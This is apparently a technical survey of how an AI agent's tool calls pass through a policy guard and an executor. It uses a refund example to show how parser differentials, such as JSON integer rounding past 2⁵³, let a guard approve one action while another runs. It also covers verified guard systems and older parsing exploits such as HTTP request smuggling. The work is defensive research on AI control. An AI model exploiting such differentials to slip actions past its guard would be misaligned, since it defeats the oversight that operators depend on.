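# Parser differentials between language-model output and verified tool calls

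## How model text becomes an action

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act, for instance by looking up an order or sending an email. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool call, meaning a request to run a named function with given arguments, other programs have to find the request, decode it, decide whether to allow it and carry it out. The guard is the component that allows or refuses a call before it runs, and the executor is the component that decodes an allowed call and runs it. Each converts the text into values separately. If they get different values from the same text, the guard approves one action and the executor performs another. Programmers call this disagreement a parser differential. It matters most when the guard is verified, meaning that its decision rule has been proved to satisfy a stated policy, because the proof applies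 only to the values the guard read.

A refund is a convenient example. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* mentions refunds for lost orders as something a tool might issue, and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* builds its example policy around a refund tool. Suppose a shop owes a customer 42.50, the customer's account number is 9314067825501847, and nobody has mentioned a currency.

### The tool and its schema

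The programs involved exchange most of their data as JSON, a text format that nearly every programming language supports. A JSON document is a number, a string in quotation marks, `true`, `false`, `null`, a list, or an object, which pairs names with values inside braces. Before a program can compare the characters `42.50` with a limit, a parser must convert them into a number. A parser takes a string of bytes and either returns a structured value or rejects the string. Serialization is the opposite step, writing a value out as bytes.

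Before the model can ask for a refund, a developer has to declare the refund tool. The declaration of a tool's argument names, types and defaults is its schema, which developers usually write in JSON Schema, a vocabulary for describing JSON documents that is itself JSON:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund a payment to a customer's account",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
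    "properties": {
      "account_number": { "type": "integer" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "currency": { "type": "string", "default": "USD" }
    },
    "required": ["account_number", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The account number and the amount are required in this declaration, and the currency is optional. Several programs will use the declaration, including the model. According to OpenAI, its servers insert function definitions into the model's system message, the block of instructions at the start of the prompt, so the model receives the schema as part of the prompt text.

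API settings affect how a tool call represents a missing value. In OpenAI's strict mode, which holds the model's arguments to the schema, the developer has to list every field as required and mark optional ones by also permitting `null`. A missing currency therefore arrives as `"currency": null` in strict mode, while without it the field is left out.

### From the model's text to the agent program

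The model now writes its request. In one common format the text consists of a marker that opens a tool call, a JSON object, and a marker that closes the call. The object reads:

```json
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"account_number": 9314067825501847, "amount": 42.50}}
```

The inference server, which runs the model and answers requests over a network, is the first program to read the model's text. Model families use different formats, so the server needs a parser for each. vLLM is a widely used open-source inference server. Its documentation, *Tool Calling*, lists about 25 parsers, and the operator picks one with a flag at start-up. Some read JSON, some read XML-like tags, and others read a list of Python-style function calls. Depending on the configuration, the server may also force the model to follow the schema as it writes. In automatic mode, where the model decides whether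 to call a tool, that constraint depends on a `strict` setting on at least one tool, according to the newer edition of *Tool Calling*.

After locating the call, the server also rewrites its arguments. In vLLM's source code, the *hermes tool parser*, which handles the format above, decodes the JSON and then serializes the arguments into a new string. EasyDeL, another inference library, has nearly identical code for the same format. With Python's standard JSON functions, this round trip turns `42.50` into `42.5`. The change is harmless because the value is the same, but the text that the application receives already differs from the text that the model wrote before any guard is involved. If decoding fails, both parsers return the model's whole output as ordinary text with no tool call.

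The application then receives the call in roughly this form:

```json
{
  "id": "call_81",
  "type": "function",
  "function": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": "{\"account_number\": 9314067825501847, \"amount\": 42.5}"
  }
}
```

The value of `arguments` is a string that contains a second JSON document, so reading the call takes two parses. The backslashes keep the inner quotation marks from ending the outer string early. The client library, which the application uses to call the API, parses the outer document and returns `arguments` as a string. The agent program has to parse that string itself. OpenAI's guide shows how to do this with `JSON.parse` in JavaScript, `json.loads` in Python and `json.Unmarshal` in Go. All three can parse the guide's example argument, a sign of the zodiac.

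### Through the guard to the effect

An agent program can call the refund function directly, but many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. An MCP client uses JSON messages to get the names and schemas of a server's tools and later to call one of them. In the July 2026 revision of the standard, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call carries its arguments as a JSON object rather than a string. An agent that received the string above therefore has to decode it and write a new JSON message containing the result.

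The same revision lets a tool's schema mark a parameter to be copied into an HTTP header, one of the labelled lines before the body of a web request, so that proxies and load balancers can act on the value without parsing the body. If the refund tool marked `currency` this way, the request would contain the currency in both the header and the body, and different programs could read different copies.

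A policy check can run at this point. AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, includes a gateway between the agent and its remote tools that blocks every call no policy permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that permits refunds below 500. The rules are written in Cedar, a language AWS designed for such permissions, and Cedar policies do not operate on JSON text. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that the service generates a Cedar schema from the tools' declarations and maps each JSON type to a Cedar type. An integer becomes a `Long`, and a number with a fractional part becomes a `Decimal`. Cedar has no floating-point numbers, and AWS's *Limitations* restricts a `Decimal` to four decimal places and a set range. The policy engine therefore evaluates a typed copy of the refund. A tool written in Python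 or JavaScript will, by default, store the amount in its own copy as a floating-point number, though the two copies agree for 42.50.

If the guard allows the call, the gateway passes it to the tool server, which is the executor. The server parses the request, checks the arguments (the protocol requires it to validate all tool inputs), handles the missing currency, and sends its own request to a payment service, which transfers the money.

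*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "hop" for a step in such a path where one side writes the call out and the next side parses it. The refund makes five hops.

| Hop | Writer | Reader | Form of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | Inference server | JSON object between two markers |
| 2 | Inference server | Client library, then agent program | JSON string inside a JSON response |
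| 3 | Agent program | Guard | MCP request with a JSON object |
| 4 | Guard | Executor | MCP request, either the original bytes or a new document |
| 5 | Executor | Payment service | The payment service's own format |

That makes six parses, since the second hop needs two. The guard performs the fourth. The earlier steps have already shaped the text it receives, and two more programs read the call after the guard has decided.

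Other tools run a program on the same machine. An agent that writes software spends much of its time using such tools, usually through a shell, a program that reads a line of text as a command. The shell splits the line at its spaces, gives special meaning to quotation marks and certain other characters, and produces an argument vector, the list of strings that an operating system hands to a program. A file name such as `March refunds.csv` becomes two arguments unless it is quoted. Yang and colleagues also count five hops for a shell command. The agent's software serializes the tool call, a wrapper on the host machine passes the command to the shell, the shell parses it, the operating system hands the arguments to the program, and the program parses them again.

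### Why the guard is a separate program

Organizations often separate checking a refund from issuing it, even though using one program would be simpler, because different people are responsible for each step. In its service announcement, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), AWS stresses that security, compliance and operations teams can set rules without modifying the agent's code. AWS adds that checks inside agent or tool code become hard to audit once they are scattered across many services, and that a model whose plan nobody can trust should not enforce its own limits.

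The policy and the refund service are written in different languages because they serve different purposes. Cedar leaves out loops and stateful operations, which is a large part of why software can analyze its policies mathematically. Nobody could write a refund service under those restrictions. The service's owner will use Python, Go, JavaScript or whatever their other systems use, and MCP works with any of them. Using two languages usually means using two JSON parsers, each with its own number types.

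Some systems do not have this split. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) generates guards as Python functions from a company's written policies, and the agent's workflow runs the matching function just before it invokes the tool. A guard in that position can receive the same decoded values as the tool function, with no parsing between the check and the tool. Parsing may still follow if the tool passes the call to another system. This design has the drawback that AWS names, because the checks are part of the agent's own software.

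### Parser differentials and three other failures

A parser differential is a case in which two parsers accept the same bytes and return different values. The refund's account number produces one if the guard parses JSON with Python's standard library and the executor does so with JavaScript's:

```text
guard:     {"account_number": 9314067825501847}  →  9314067825501847
executor:  {"account_number": 9314067825501847}  →  9314067825501848
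```

Python reads the digits as a whole number of any length. JavaScript's `JSON.parse` stores every number in 64-bit floating point, which represents all whole numbers exactly only up to 2⁵³ − 1 (9,007,199,254,740,991), so it rounds this account number to the nearest value it can hold. Neither parser reports an error. The guard approves a refund to the customer, and the executor sends the money to the account with the rounded number, if one exists. Model Context Protocol imposes the same limit on integers that a tool mirrors into headers, evidently because of this hazard.

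The definition requires both parsers to accept the document and to produce different meanings from it. If the executor rejected the document, the refund would fail visibly, which is a nuisance but leaves the guard's decision intact. A difference in bytes alone, such as the change from `42.50` to `42.5`, is not enough because both spellings give the same amount.

A refund can also go wrong because the model asks for the wrong thing, though the failure looks much the same to the customer. If the model copies the account number from another customer's order, every parser on the path can read that number correctly and the money will still go to the wrong account. Yang and colleagues separate the two kinds of failure by treating the call that the model emitted as the intended action, whatever the user wanted, and checking whether each hop received that action. They studied shell calls that two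 coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, made on Windows, and compared two ways of explaining the failures. Judging from the record of calls and results attributed 95.1% of the failures to the model, although the path had caused more than half of them. This error arises because an ordinary log holds the call and its result, but not what each program in between received. That limitation applies in other settings too, but the proportions may not, because the calls came from six developers at one company.

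The policy may be wrong even when the call is parsed correctly. In AWS's refund example, the requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the policy permits only amounts `< 500`, so the guard refuses a valid refund of exactly 500. AWS describes an automated analysis tool that catches some policy mistakes, such as a rule that can never apply because it requires a customer to be in the Gold and Platinum tiers at once. The `< 500` rule is consistent, so only a comparison with the written requirement will expose the error. Zwerdling and colleagues measured how often model-written guards depart from requirements. On 61 hand-written tests, guard code from their best model passed 82% on average when people had matched the policies to the tools, and 75% when a model had done the matching.

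Finally, the tool may not behave as documented. Suppose the documentation for `issue_refund` says that the currency defaults to that of the original payment, but the code always pays in US dollars. The guard and executor can agree on every argument, including that the currency was omitted, and a customer who paid in euros will still receive the wrong amount. Comparing parsers will not find this fault. The Model Context Protocol addresses a related one by requiring clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

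## What a verified tool-call check proves, and what it assumes

The proof behind a verified guard covers only the values the guard decoded. Writing the claim in symbols shows the missing premise and suggests two ways to supply it.

### The theorem and the guarantee people want

Let b be the byte string that reaches the guard. The guard's parser G and the executor's parser E each either reject b or turn it into an action, which is a tool name with its decoded arguments. allow(a) means that the guard's decision rule permits action a, and safe(a) means that a satisfies the policy. For the shop's refunds, the policy might require that the account belong to the customer who placed the order and that the amount be below 500.

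The usual proof establishes that allow(a) implies safe(a) for every action a. Since G(b) is an action, it follows that:

```text
Proved:  for every b that G accepts,
         allow(G(b)) implies safe(G(b))
```

The quality of G plays no part in this. A broken parser that decoded every input as the same ten-dollar refund would leave the theorem true, since the theorem holds for whatever action the parser returns. An organization that deploys the guard needs a statement about the executor instead:

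```text
Wanted:  for every b that G and E both accept,
         allow(G(b)) implies safe(E(b))
```

More work on the policy or its proof cannot establish the desired statement, because the proved statement does not include E.

E also needs a boundary. For the refund, the executor sends its own request to a payment service, which parses it again. If the policy is about which account receives the money, E has to include the payment service's parser. Otherwise, the guarantee extends only as far as the executor.

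### Two premises that close the gap

The direct remedy is to assume that the parsers agree:

```text
(1) Parser agreement:  for every b that the guard allows,
                       E(b) = G(b), or E rejects b
```

The wanted statement then follows. Suppose the guard allows b. By the theorem, safe(G(b)) holds. If E rejects b, nothing runs, so the customer does not get the refund, but no policy about which refunds may go out can be violated. If E accepts b, then E(b) is the same action as G(b), so safe(E(b)) holds too.

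Alternatively, the guard can decode b into an action a, check a, and send the executor s(a), where s is the guard's own serializer. The executor never receives the original bytes.

```text
(2) Round trip:  for every action a that the guard allows,
                 E(s(a)) = a
```

Here the executor runs E(s(G(b))), which equals G(b) because of the round trip. The theorem has already shown that G(b) is safe. As before, a rejection by E would not violate the policy.

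The round trip is usually much easier to establish than parser agreement, mainly because it covers fewer strings. JSON can express one refund in many ways, since the names can come in any order, spaces can go between them, and the amount can be `42.5`, `42.50` or `4.25e1`. Parser agreement has to hold for every spelling the guard accepts, and for sufficiently expressive formats no general procedure can decide whether two parsers agree. The round trip has to hold only for the one spelling that s produces for each action. The guard's author can choose a spelling that the executor is known to handle well, ideally a canonical form (a single agreed way of writing each value).

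Rewriting also removes G from the premise, so a parsing error in the guard can cause a wrong refund but not one that violates the policy. Suppose a bug makes the guard decode an amount of 42.50 as 425. With forwarded bytes, the guard checks 425 but the customer gets 42.50, a refund the guard never checked. With rewritten bytes, the guard checks 425 and the executor pays 425. The overpayment is a real fault, but the policy still permits the refund.

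The drawback is that the guard has to intercept and replace the message, and s has to preserve everything the executor needs, including fields the policy ignores.

If safe(a) depends only on part of a, called view(a), then the premises only have to cover that part. It is enough for view(E(b)) to equal view(G(b)), or for view(E(s(a))) to equal view(a). For example, a free-text note attached to the refund can change in transit without affecting a policy about accounts and amounts. Some policies also tolerate changes to the part they check. A cap of 500 still holds if the executor drops fractions of a cent, because a smaller amount is still under the cap.

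Partial agreement can leave out fields that matter. If a policy only caps the amount, view(a) omits the account number, and the guarantee can hold in full while money goes to a stranger. Anyone relying on partial agreement has to list what the policy depends on. That list should include the tool's name and the defaults for omitted fields, since both can determine which action a set of arguments describes.

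### An ownership check that passes for the wrong account

A customer's account number might be 9007199254740993, which is 2⁵³ + 1. As in the earlier example, the guard stores whole numbers exactly and the executor uses 64-bit floating point, which keeps 53 significant binary digits. Between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴, that format can represent only even numbers, so 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2. The standard rule for ties picks the value whose last stored binary digit is zero, which is 2⁵³.

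```text
b:      "account_number": 9007199254740993
G(b):   9007199254740993   belongs to the customer     → allowed
E(b):   9007199254740992   belongs to someone else     → refunded
```

Every component worked as its author intended. The ownership lookup returned the right owner for the number it received, and allow(G(b)) and safe(G(b)) are both true. But safe(E(b)) is false, and parser agreement fails because E accepted b and returned a different account than G did.

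Rewriting the call does not by itself prevent the rounding. If s writes the account number as the same sixteen digits, E rounds it again, and E(s(a)) is not a. But the fault is now easier to find and fix, because it involves a particular value and one way of writing it. The guard could refuse whole numbers above 2⁵³ − 1, or the shop could change the tool's schema so that account numbers are sent as strings.

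If the guard does the rounding instead, it decodes the request as account 9007199254740992 and checks who owns that account. If it then forwards the original bytes, an executor that parses the number exactly pays 9007199254740993, whose owner the guard never checked. If it rewrites the call with the rounded number, the executor receives 9007199254740992, the account that passed, so the ownership policy holds even though the model's request has changed.

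This number is the smallest positive integer that the format cannot represent, so a shop with ten-digit account numbers would never have this problem. About 11% of sixteen-digit numbers are above 2⁵³, and every odd one among them changes. If a shop's account numbers were spread evenly across the sixteen-digit range, about one in eighteen would change.

### Why rare disagreements still count

Designers of guards often assume nothing about the model. In *Sapien*, a paper on the policy engine of that name, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume an adversary who can make the agent's model propose arbitrary tool calls. In a formal proof, such a model is a nondeterministic component that may emit any string at any time. This is a large part of a verified guard's appeal, because a theorem that holds for every string still holds when the model changes. In *NOMOS*, a paper on compiling written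 policies into rules, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) enforced the same compiled rules on agents built on Gemma 4 26B and Llama 3.3 70B, and argue from this that an operator could swap one model for the other without recompiling.

If the theorem lets the model write anything, its premise must cover every string the guard would allow, including strings no model has written yet. The guard and executor must read each of them the same way. A log of ordinary traffic cannot establish that. If a team compares the two readings for 100,000 independent calls and finds no difference, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate of disagreement is below about 3 in 100,000. At a million calls a day, there could still be up to about 30 disagreements daily.

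Even that bound applies only to traffic like that in the log. A new model may format numbers differently, a new tool may take longer identifiers, and a shop may start issuing sixteen-digit account numbers. The theorem still holds after these changes, but a premise inferred from old logs may become false. A team with only this evidence can make a statistical claim about its current traffic, which may be good enough for small refunds, but it should not call the result a proof about execution.

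The team can, however, shrink the set of strings on which the parsers must agree. That set includes only inputs that the guard allows, so a stricter guard leaves less to prove. A guard that refuses whole numbers above 2⁵³ − 1 prevents the mismatch in the account-number example, whatever the model writes. Programs that run before the guard also narrow the set. In the refund's path, the agent program decodes the call and writes a new MCP request, so the guard receives only strings that this program can produce. Constrained decoding, which restricts a model's next token so that its output stays within a grammar, can have a similar effect earlier in the path. Anyone who relies on either the agent program or constrained decoding adds another program to the assumptions, and must check the argument again when that program changes.

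### Guards that start from decoded arguments

Most published work on guards describes how to write a good policy and enforce it, typically starting after the tool call has been parsed. In the NOMOS system, a language model proposes rules from a company's policy document, and ordinary code then checks the proposals. At run time, the gate calls CHECK(tool, args, facts) with arguments that are already structured and facts taken from earlier tool results and what the user said. The NOMOS compiler has a pass called PARSE, but it splits the policy document into clauses and doesn't parse tool calls.

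"Verified" means less here than in the theorem above. The static checks establish that a rule can operate. In the retail tests, for instance, the model turned a requirement to authenticate customers into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it. A check on which tools can satisfy a rule's condition caught the deadlock. The structural checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. Yu and colleagues state that these checks do not establish that a rule means the same as its policy sentence. A deployer therefore has no proof that allow(a) implies safe(a), even before considering parsers.

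The check that comes closest to parsing compares the argument names in a rule with those in the tool's schema. In the version of the gate built for AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that handle email, banking and similar tasks, the model attached a rule that reads an argument called `recipient` to an email tool whose argument is called `recipients`. The rule was a prohibition whose condition counts as false when the argument is absent, so it could never block anything. The check exposes this mismatch, but it would not expose an account number that the gate and the tool decode differently, because the argument names would still match.

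The treatment of absent arguments also matters when the executor fills in omitted fields. Suppose the shop wrote a rule in the same style prohibiting refunds in any currency but that of the original payment. A call with no currency would not trigger the rule, and the executor would then fill in US dollars. Parser agreement would fail on a field that the policy depends on, because the executor's action would have a currency that the guard's action lacked. For clauses about confirmation and authorization, Yu and colleagues prefer preconditions, which block a call until some condition holds, because a missing fact then leads to a refusal.

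Their measurements are stronger evidence for the rules than for the whole path. On the airline tasks, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the calls that change data. The researchers counted violations by replaying recorded calls against a separate, hand-written set of rules. A replay uses the recorded arguments, so it would probably miss a tool that had decoded them differently. A replay can also give a different result from the live run, as with one retail call that the live gate allowed but the compiled rules refuse on replay. Because the gate is deterministic, its inputs or its state must have differed between the two runs.

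Sapien also receives decoded arguments. For each task, a language model writes a policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. The policy is an expression that describes the permitted sequences of tool calls. The engine compiles it into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules, called transitions, for moving between them. Before each call, the program running the agent invokes can_advance(a, p) with the tool's name and arguments. The automaton permits the call if some current state has a matching transition.

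Tiffany and colleagues do not prove that the permitted calls are safe. Their central requirement is that the policy reflects what the user wants, which they call informal. They support it by design, since the model that writes the initial policy receives only the user's request and the tool documentation. Their security evaluation treats the agent's model as fully compromised, and by their count the policies rule out 93–95% of the attack cases on AgentDojo. Treating the model as compromised is right, but the analysis covers which calls the policy allows, not how each tool decodes them.

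Two of the stated assumptions are close to the missing premise, but neither supplies it. The first is that nothing can bypass the engine, so every proposed call passes through it. The executor can still decode a call differently after the engine has checked it. The second is that tools behave as documented. Very complete documentation might specify how a tool parses numbers and fills in defaults, but documentation for an ordinary refund tool would explain what the tool does with an account number without specifying the number format, which is left to the JSON library.

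Sapien's policies can also refer to earlier results, for example by requiring that a payment match an invoice the agent has read. The decision then depends on a history h as well as the action, so the premise has to cover both. Suppose a guard stored numbers as floating point and required the refund account to appear in the order's payment record. If the record contained 9007199254740993 and the call used 9007199254740992, the guard would decode both as the same number and find a match. Agreement about the call alone would not reveal this error, because it arises when the guard parses the history.

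Some arguments are also code in another language. For Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, Tiffany and colleagues had the policies constrain the text of terminal commands, such as by requiring the command to be `grep`, a text-search program. The guard and executor may receive the same string and still parse it into different actions, because a shell has yet to split it into an argument vector. For a tool that runs arbitrary Python code, the paper acknowledges that conditions on arguments cannot check the source against the user's intent.

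### Guards whose arguments a language model fills in

The most conventional proof among these systems belongs to Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*. A language model writes a policy function in Python together with conditions that should hold before and after it runs. Nagini, a program verifier for Python, then tries to prove what logicians call a Hoare triple:

```text
{C_pre}  p  {C_post}
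```

A successful proof shows that if the precondition C_pre holds when the function p starts, the postcondition C_post holds when it finishes. For the shop, C_pre could require a numeric amount, and C_post could require p to return a refusal whenever the amount is 500 or more. If the proof fails, the language model receives the verifier's error and revises the function or the conditions. The loop ends when the proof succeeds or after a maximum number of rounds, so a deployer should confirm that the proof succeeded for a given function.

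The proof covers only what the function does with its arguments. At run time, another language model extracts those arguments from text containing the agent's prompt, the agent's output and other available context. It returns them as a dictionary with the names and types the function requires. Miculicich and colleagues chose this design because the agent's data may be unstructured and fixed extraction code would make the system less flexible. They instruct the model that writes the policy not to extract arguments with Python's string functions.

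In the notation above, G is now a language model, and it does more than decode the text. In the worked example in its prompt, the text asks for an email to one address and to a second person by name, and the model looks up that person's address in the output of an earlier step. The result may be a sensible account of what the agent is doing, but nothing ensures that it equals the arguments the email tool will receive. The same text can also produce different dictionaries on different runs, so G(b) may not be a single value. For the refund, the guarantee would depend on a model copying sixteen digits correctly every time. The proof also no longer applies if the model returns the amount as a string when C_pre requires a number.

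VeriGuard's tests measure the complete system, including the step that fills in the arguments. On EICU-AC, a benchmark of access rules for hospital databases, VeriGuard made the right decision in every case. On Mind2Web-SC, which tests whether an agent blocks web activities that its rules forbid for certain users, accuracy was between 95.1% and 97.2% depending on the model, so a pipeline containing a formal proof can still make a few wrong decisions in every hundred. The published totals do not separate mistakes in the conditions from mistakes in the arguments, so it is unclear from them how often the argument step fails.

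Much of this risk looks avoidable for tool calls. Their arguments are already structured, so a short piece of code could pass them to the verified function wherever the policy needs nothing else. The check would still assume that the parsers agree, but that is a far more definite assumption.

### Policies in SMT and Cedar

In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) criticize VeriGuard for often verifying policy logic separately from the states that agents encounter at run time. They instead describe each situation with the same kind of record in both verification and the run-time check. Each record is a fixed list of properties that have a limited number of possible values, such as whether the task permits this tool or whether an argument came from an untrusted source.

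The proof uses Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. Here it searches for a counterexample:

```text
there exist a record r and a decision v such that
    r is a legal record,
    the policies give decision v for r, and
    r and v violate a security assertion
```

If the solver finds a legal record that violates the assertion, the policies have a gap or a conflict, and the system revises them. If it reports that no such record exists, the assertion holds for every legal record. The check covers the policies together instead of one at a time.

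However, "all cases" here means all records, and something has to produce each record. Ordinary code computes some properties from structured data, a language model determines others by interpreting text, and a third group combines the first two with "and", "or" and "not". The model determines where an argument came from. Zhang and colleagues limit it to choosing among fixed values, so it doesn't make the final decision, but it can still choose the wrong value.

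The records also omit most concrete values, so that one policy can apply to many resources. For the shop, a record might contain "the account belongs to the customer: yes" but not the account number. The guard would compute that answer from its own decoded copy. When account 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992 in the executor, the record stays the same and the solver's result stays valid, but the "yes" no longer describes the account that gets the money. The shared vocabulary connects the proof to the guard, but the connection from the guard to the executor still rests on an assumption. The closest assumption that Zhang and colleagues state is that no action takes effect without passing their check.

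Yu and colleagues describe two related projects. In one, Mondl and colleagues have a language model turn an agent's instructions into Cedar policies and check each attempt with Cedar's analyzer, which looks for policies that conflict or can never affect a decision. In the other, Winston and colleagues translate rules about tool use into SMT constraints with human guidance, and a solver evaluates the constraints at every call. Checks of this kind can establish facts about a policy for every request that the policy language can express. By the time these checks apply, the requests are typed values, as they are in AWS's gateway.

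Exact types can even widen the gap between the policy analysis and the executor. SMT solvers normally use unbounded integers, so they treat account numbers 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 1 as different. An executor written in JavaScript represents both as the same number by default. A policy analysis that is more precise than the executor will therefore correctly distinguish actions that the executor then treats as the same.

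Zwerdling and colleagues generate Python guards that run just before their tools. A language model revises the guards until they pass a type checker and a set of generated tests, or until it runs out of attempts, so there is no proof that allow(a) implies safe(a). But parser agreement holds automatically if the workflow gives the guard and the tool the same decoded values and the guard doesn't change them.

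## When agreement between two parsers can be proved

When a guard and an executor parse a call separately, someone has to show that the two parsers agree. Researchers studied this problem in network protocols and databases well before AI agents existed. Their results indicate which pairs of parsers can be proved to agree and how strong that agreement is.

### Input as a language

Language-theoretic security (LangSec) treats the inputs a program should accept as a formal language, which is a precisely defined set of strings. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) argues that a program should check that a whole message belongs to this language before acting on any part of it. Many programs instead spread small checks through their code. A refund service written that way might parse the account number and put a hold on the customer's account,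 then find that the amount is malformed and that it should have rejected the message.

Sassaman and colleagues also advise designers to keep the language as simple as the task allows. Formal language theory classifies languages by the machine needed to recognize them. A machine with a fixed number of states can recognize a regular language, such as the set of sixteen-digit account numbers. Nesting to any depth, as in JSON objects that contain other objects, also requires a stack. Languages that a machine with a stack can recognize are called context-free. The most expressive languages need a general-purpose computer, and for some of them no procedure can reliably reject every invalid input. Sassaman and colleagues regard each increase in power as a privilege the designer grants to whoever writes the input.

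A checker can also fail because it is too weak for its format. Several research tools for screening database queries modelled the permitted queries as a regular language, and one group defended this by reporting that programs did not build nested queries in practice. Sassaman and colleagues found four recursive constructions in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, that a regular model cannot represent exactly, including balanced parentheses.

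Their principle for systems with several components is that programs exchanging messages must parse those messages equivalently. They state this in almost the same form as the round-trip premise, which requires that decoding what the sender encoded return the sender's message.

### Three disagreements in older software

A web request often passes through a proxy, which may check it, before reaching the server. One connection can carry many requests, so both programs have to work out where each one ends. HTTP lets the sender either state the length of a request's body in a Content-Length header or send the body in chunks, each preceded by its size, with an empty chunk at the end. If a request uses both methods and the programs rely on different ones, they disagree about where the request ends. The server may then treat the tail of an approved request as a new request that the proxy never examined.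 Programmers call this HTTP request smuggling.

*Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) models each parser as a yes-or-no choice about chunks, which then determines the boundary:

```text
body ends at:  the final chunk      if the parser uses chunked coding
               the stated length    if it does not, and a length is present
               zero bytes           otherwise
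```

The paper proves that all parsers in its class agree on any request with at most one of two marks, a length or a chunk header. With neither mark, they all take the body to be empty. With only a length, none of them finds chunks, so they all use the length. With only a standard chunk header, they all use the chunks, because every parser in the class recognizes every well-formed chunk header. A proxy that refuses requests with both marks will therefore agree with the server, provided that the server's parser belongs to the class. The proof does not require comparing the parsers' code.

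The second disagreement involved the certificates that browsers rely on when connecting to websites. In a certificate, a certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to a domain name. Sassaman and colleagues describe names that contained a zero byte. The certificate format stores a name along with its length, so the authority's software read the whole name and checked the domain at its end, which the applicant controlled. Vulnerable browsers handled the name as a string in the C programming language, which stops at the first zero byte, so they read only the beginning, which could be the name of a well-known payment site. The signature remained valid because it covered the bytes, which were the same for both programs.

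The third case involved JSON itself. Apache CouchDB, a database that stores JSON documents, keeps each user account as a document with a field for the user's roles. In 2017 its developers fixed a flaw in how it handled a document that contained this field twice. A JavaScript validation function checked that ordinary users did not assign themselves roles, but the JavaScript parser kept only the last copy of a repeated field. The database's own Erlang code kept both copies and used the first to look up the user's permissions. A user could therefore pass the check and still become an administrator. Sassaman and colleagues had described a close parallel in web addresses six years earlier. The standard for addresses does not specify what a repeated parameter means, so web programs handle it differently.

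### Which comparisons a procedure can decide

The simplest form of agreement is that two parsers accept exactly the same strings. For regular languages, a program can always determine whether they do by running the parsers' deterministic finite automata side by side on the same input and recording the pair of states they are in. If the automata have m and n states, there are at most m × n pairs, so the program can check every pair reachable from the start. The languages differ exactly when, in at least one of these pairs, one state is accepting and the other is not.

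A parser with a stack can have unlimited configurations, so this method no longer works. Procedures still exist for deciding whether two parsers agree on deterministic context-free languages, which a parser with a stack can read without guessing which rule applies, but none has a practical bound on its running time. For context-free grammars in general, no procedure gives the right answer for every pair. Containment, the question of whether one language lies entirely inside another, is undecidable even for deterministic context-free languages. Containment matters to a team that wants its guard to accept only calls that the executor will also accept.

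| Class of language | Example | Do two grammars accept the same strings? | Is one language inside the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A refund object with a fixed set of simple fields | Decidable | Decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | JSON with unlimited nesting | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Context-free in general | Grammars that can give one string several parse trees | Undecidable | Undecidable |

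An unambiguous context-free grammar, meaning one that gives each string at most one parse tree, is not always deterministic, though Sassaman and colleagues write that it is. For example, the grammar S → 0S0 | 1S1 | ε, where ε is the empty string, generates the even-length palindromes of 0s and 1s. It is unambiguous, but a parser reading from left to right cannot tell when it has reached the middle. Whether equivalence is decidable for all unambiguous grammars is an open problem, so a designer who wants the decidability result needs a deterministic grammar.

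They also place any format with length fields above the context-free class. *A Language-theoretic View on Network Protocols* (2016) points out that a length field of bounded size has finitely many values, so the format can still be regular. Checking whether two words of bounded length are equal is also a regular problem, but context-free grammars cannot express it compactly. Checking a JSON object for repeated names involves such comparisons, which helps explain why programmers usually do it in code outside the grammar.

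*CBCL* (2026), a proposed language for messages between agents, uses the deterministic context-free class for this reason. Every language in the class has an unambiguous grammar, so the designers of an extension do not have to prove unambiguity again for each new version. CBCL relies on canonical serialization to limit encoding differences that the grammar does not cover.

The main obstacle for a guard is that these results apply to grammars, while the guard and the executor use JSON libraries, which are ordinary programs. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs agree. Applying a result about grammars first requires a proof that each library implements its grammar. Undecidability at the grammar level is a lesser problem, because JSON's grammar is deterministic and a typical tool's arguments are simpler still.

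Undecidability doesn't rule out a proof that a particular pair of parsers agree. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that equivalence for complex protocols "cannot in practice be checked", which goes further than the theorem. If two parsers are written with such a proof in mind, the proof may be short.

### Accepting the same strings and returning the same values

Two parsers can accept the same strings and still give a guard and an executor different actions. *Intrinsic Verification of Parsers and Formal Grammar Theory in Dependent Lambek Calculus* (2025) uses the standard distinction between weak equivalence, where two grammars accept the same strings, and strong equivalence, where their parse trees also correspond. For example, two weakly equivalent grammars may parse `8 - 3 - 2` differently, one as `(8 - 3) - 2`, which is 3, and the other as `8 - (3 - 2)`, which is 7.

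For a guard to rely on it, a proof that two parsers agree has to cover how they convert digits to numbers, as well as the trees they produce. In the account-number example, the Python and JavaScript parsers find the same sixteen digits in the same field but convert them to different numbers. Grammars normally leave this conversion to other code.

*Leapfrog* (Doenges, Kappé and colleagues, 2022) comes close to such a proof for network packets. The tool tries to prove, in the Coq proof assistant, that two packet parsers accept the same packets. It models each parser as a state machine that copies bits from the packet into variables of fixed size. The side-by-side method would have to track the contents of these variables as well as the states, and even a small example with five states has about 2¹²⁸ combinations. So Leapfrog describes large sets of combinations with formulas and uses an SMT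 solver to reason about them. It also skips stretches of input where both machines are only collecting bits.

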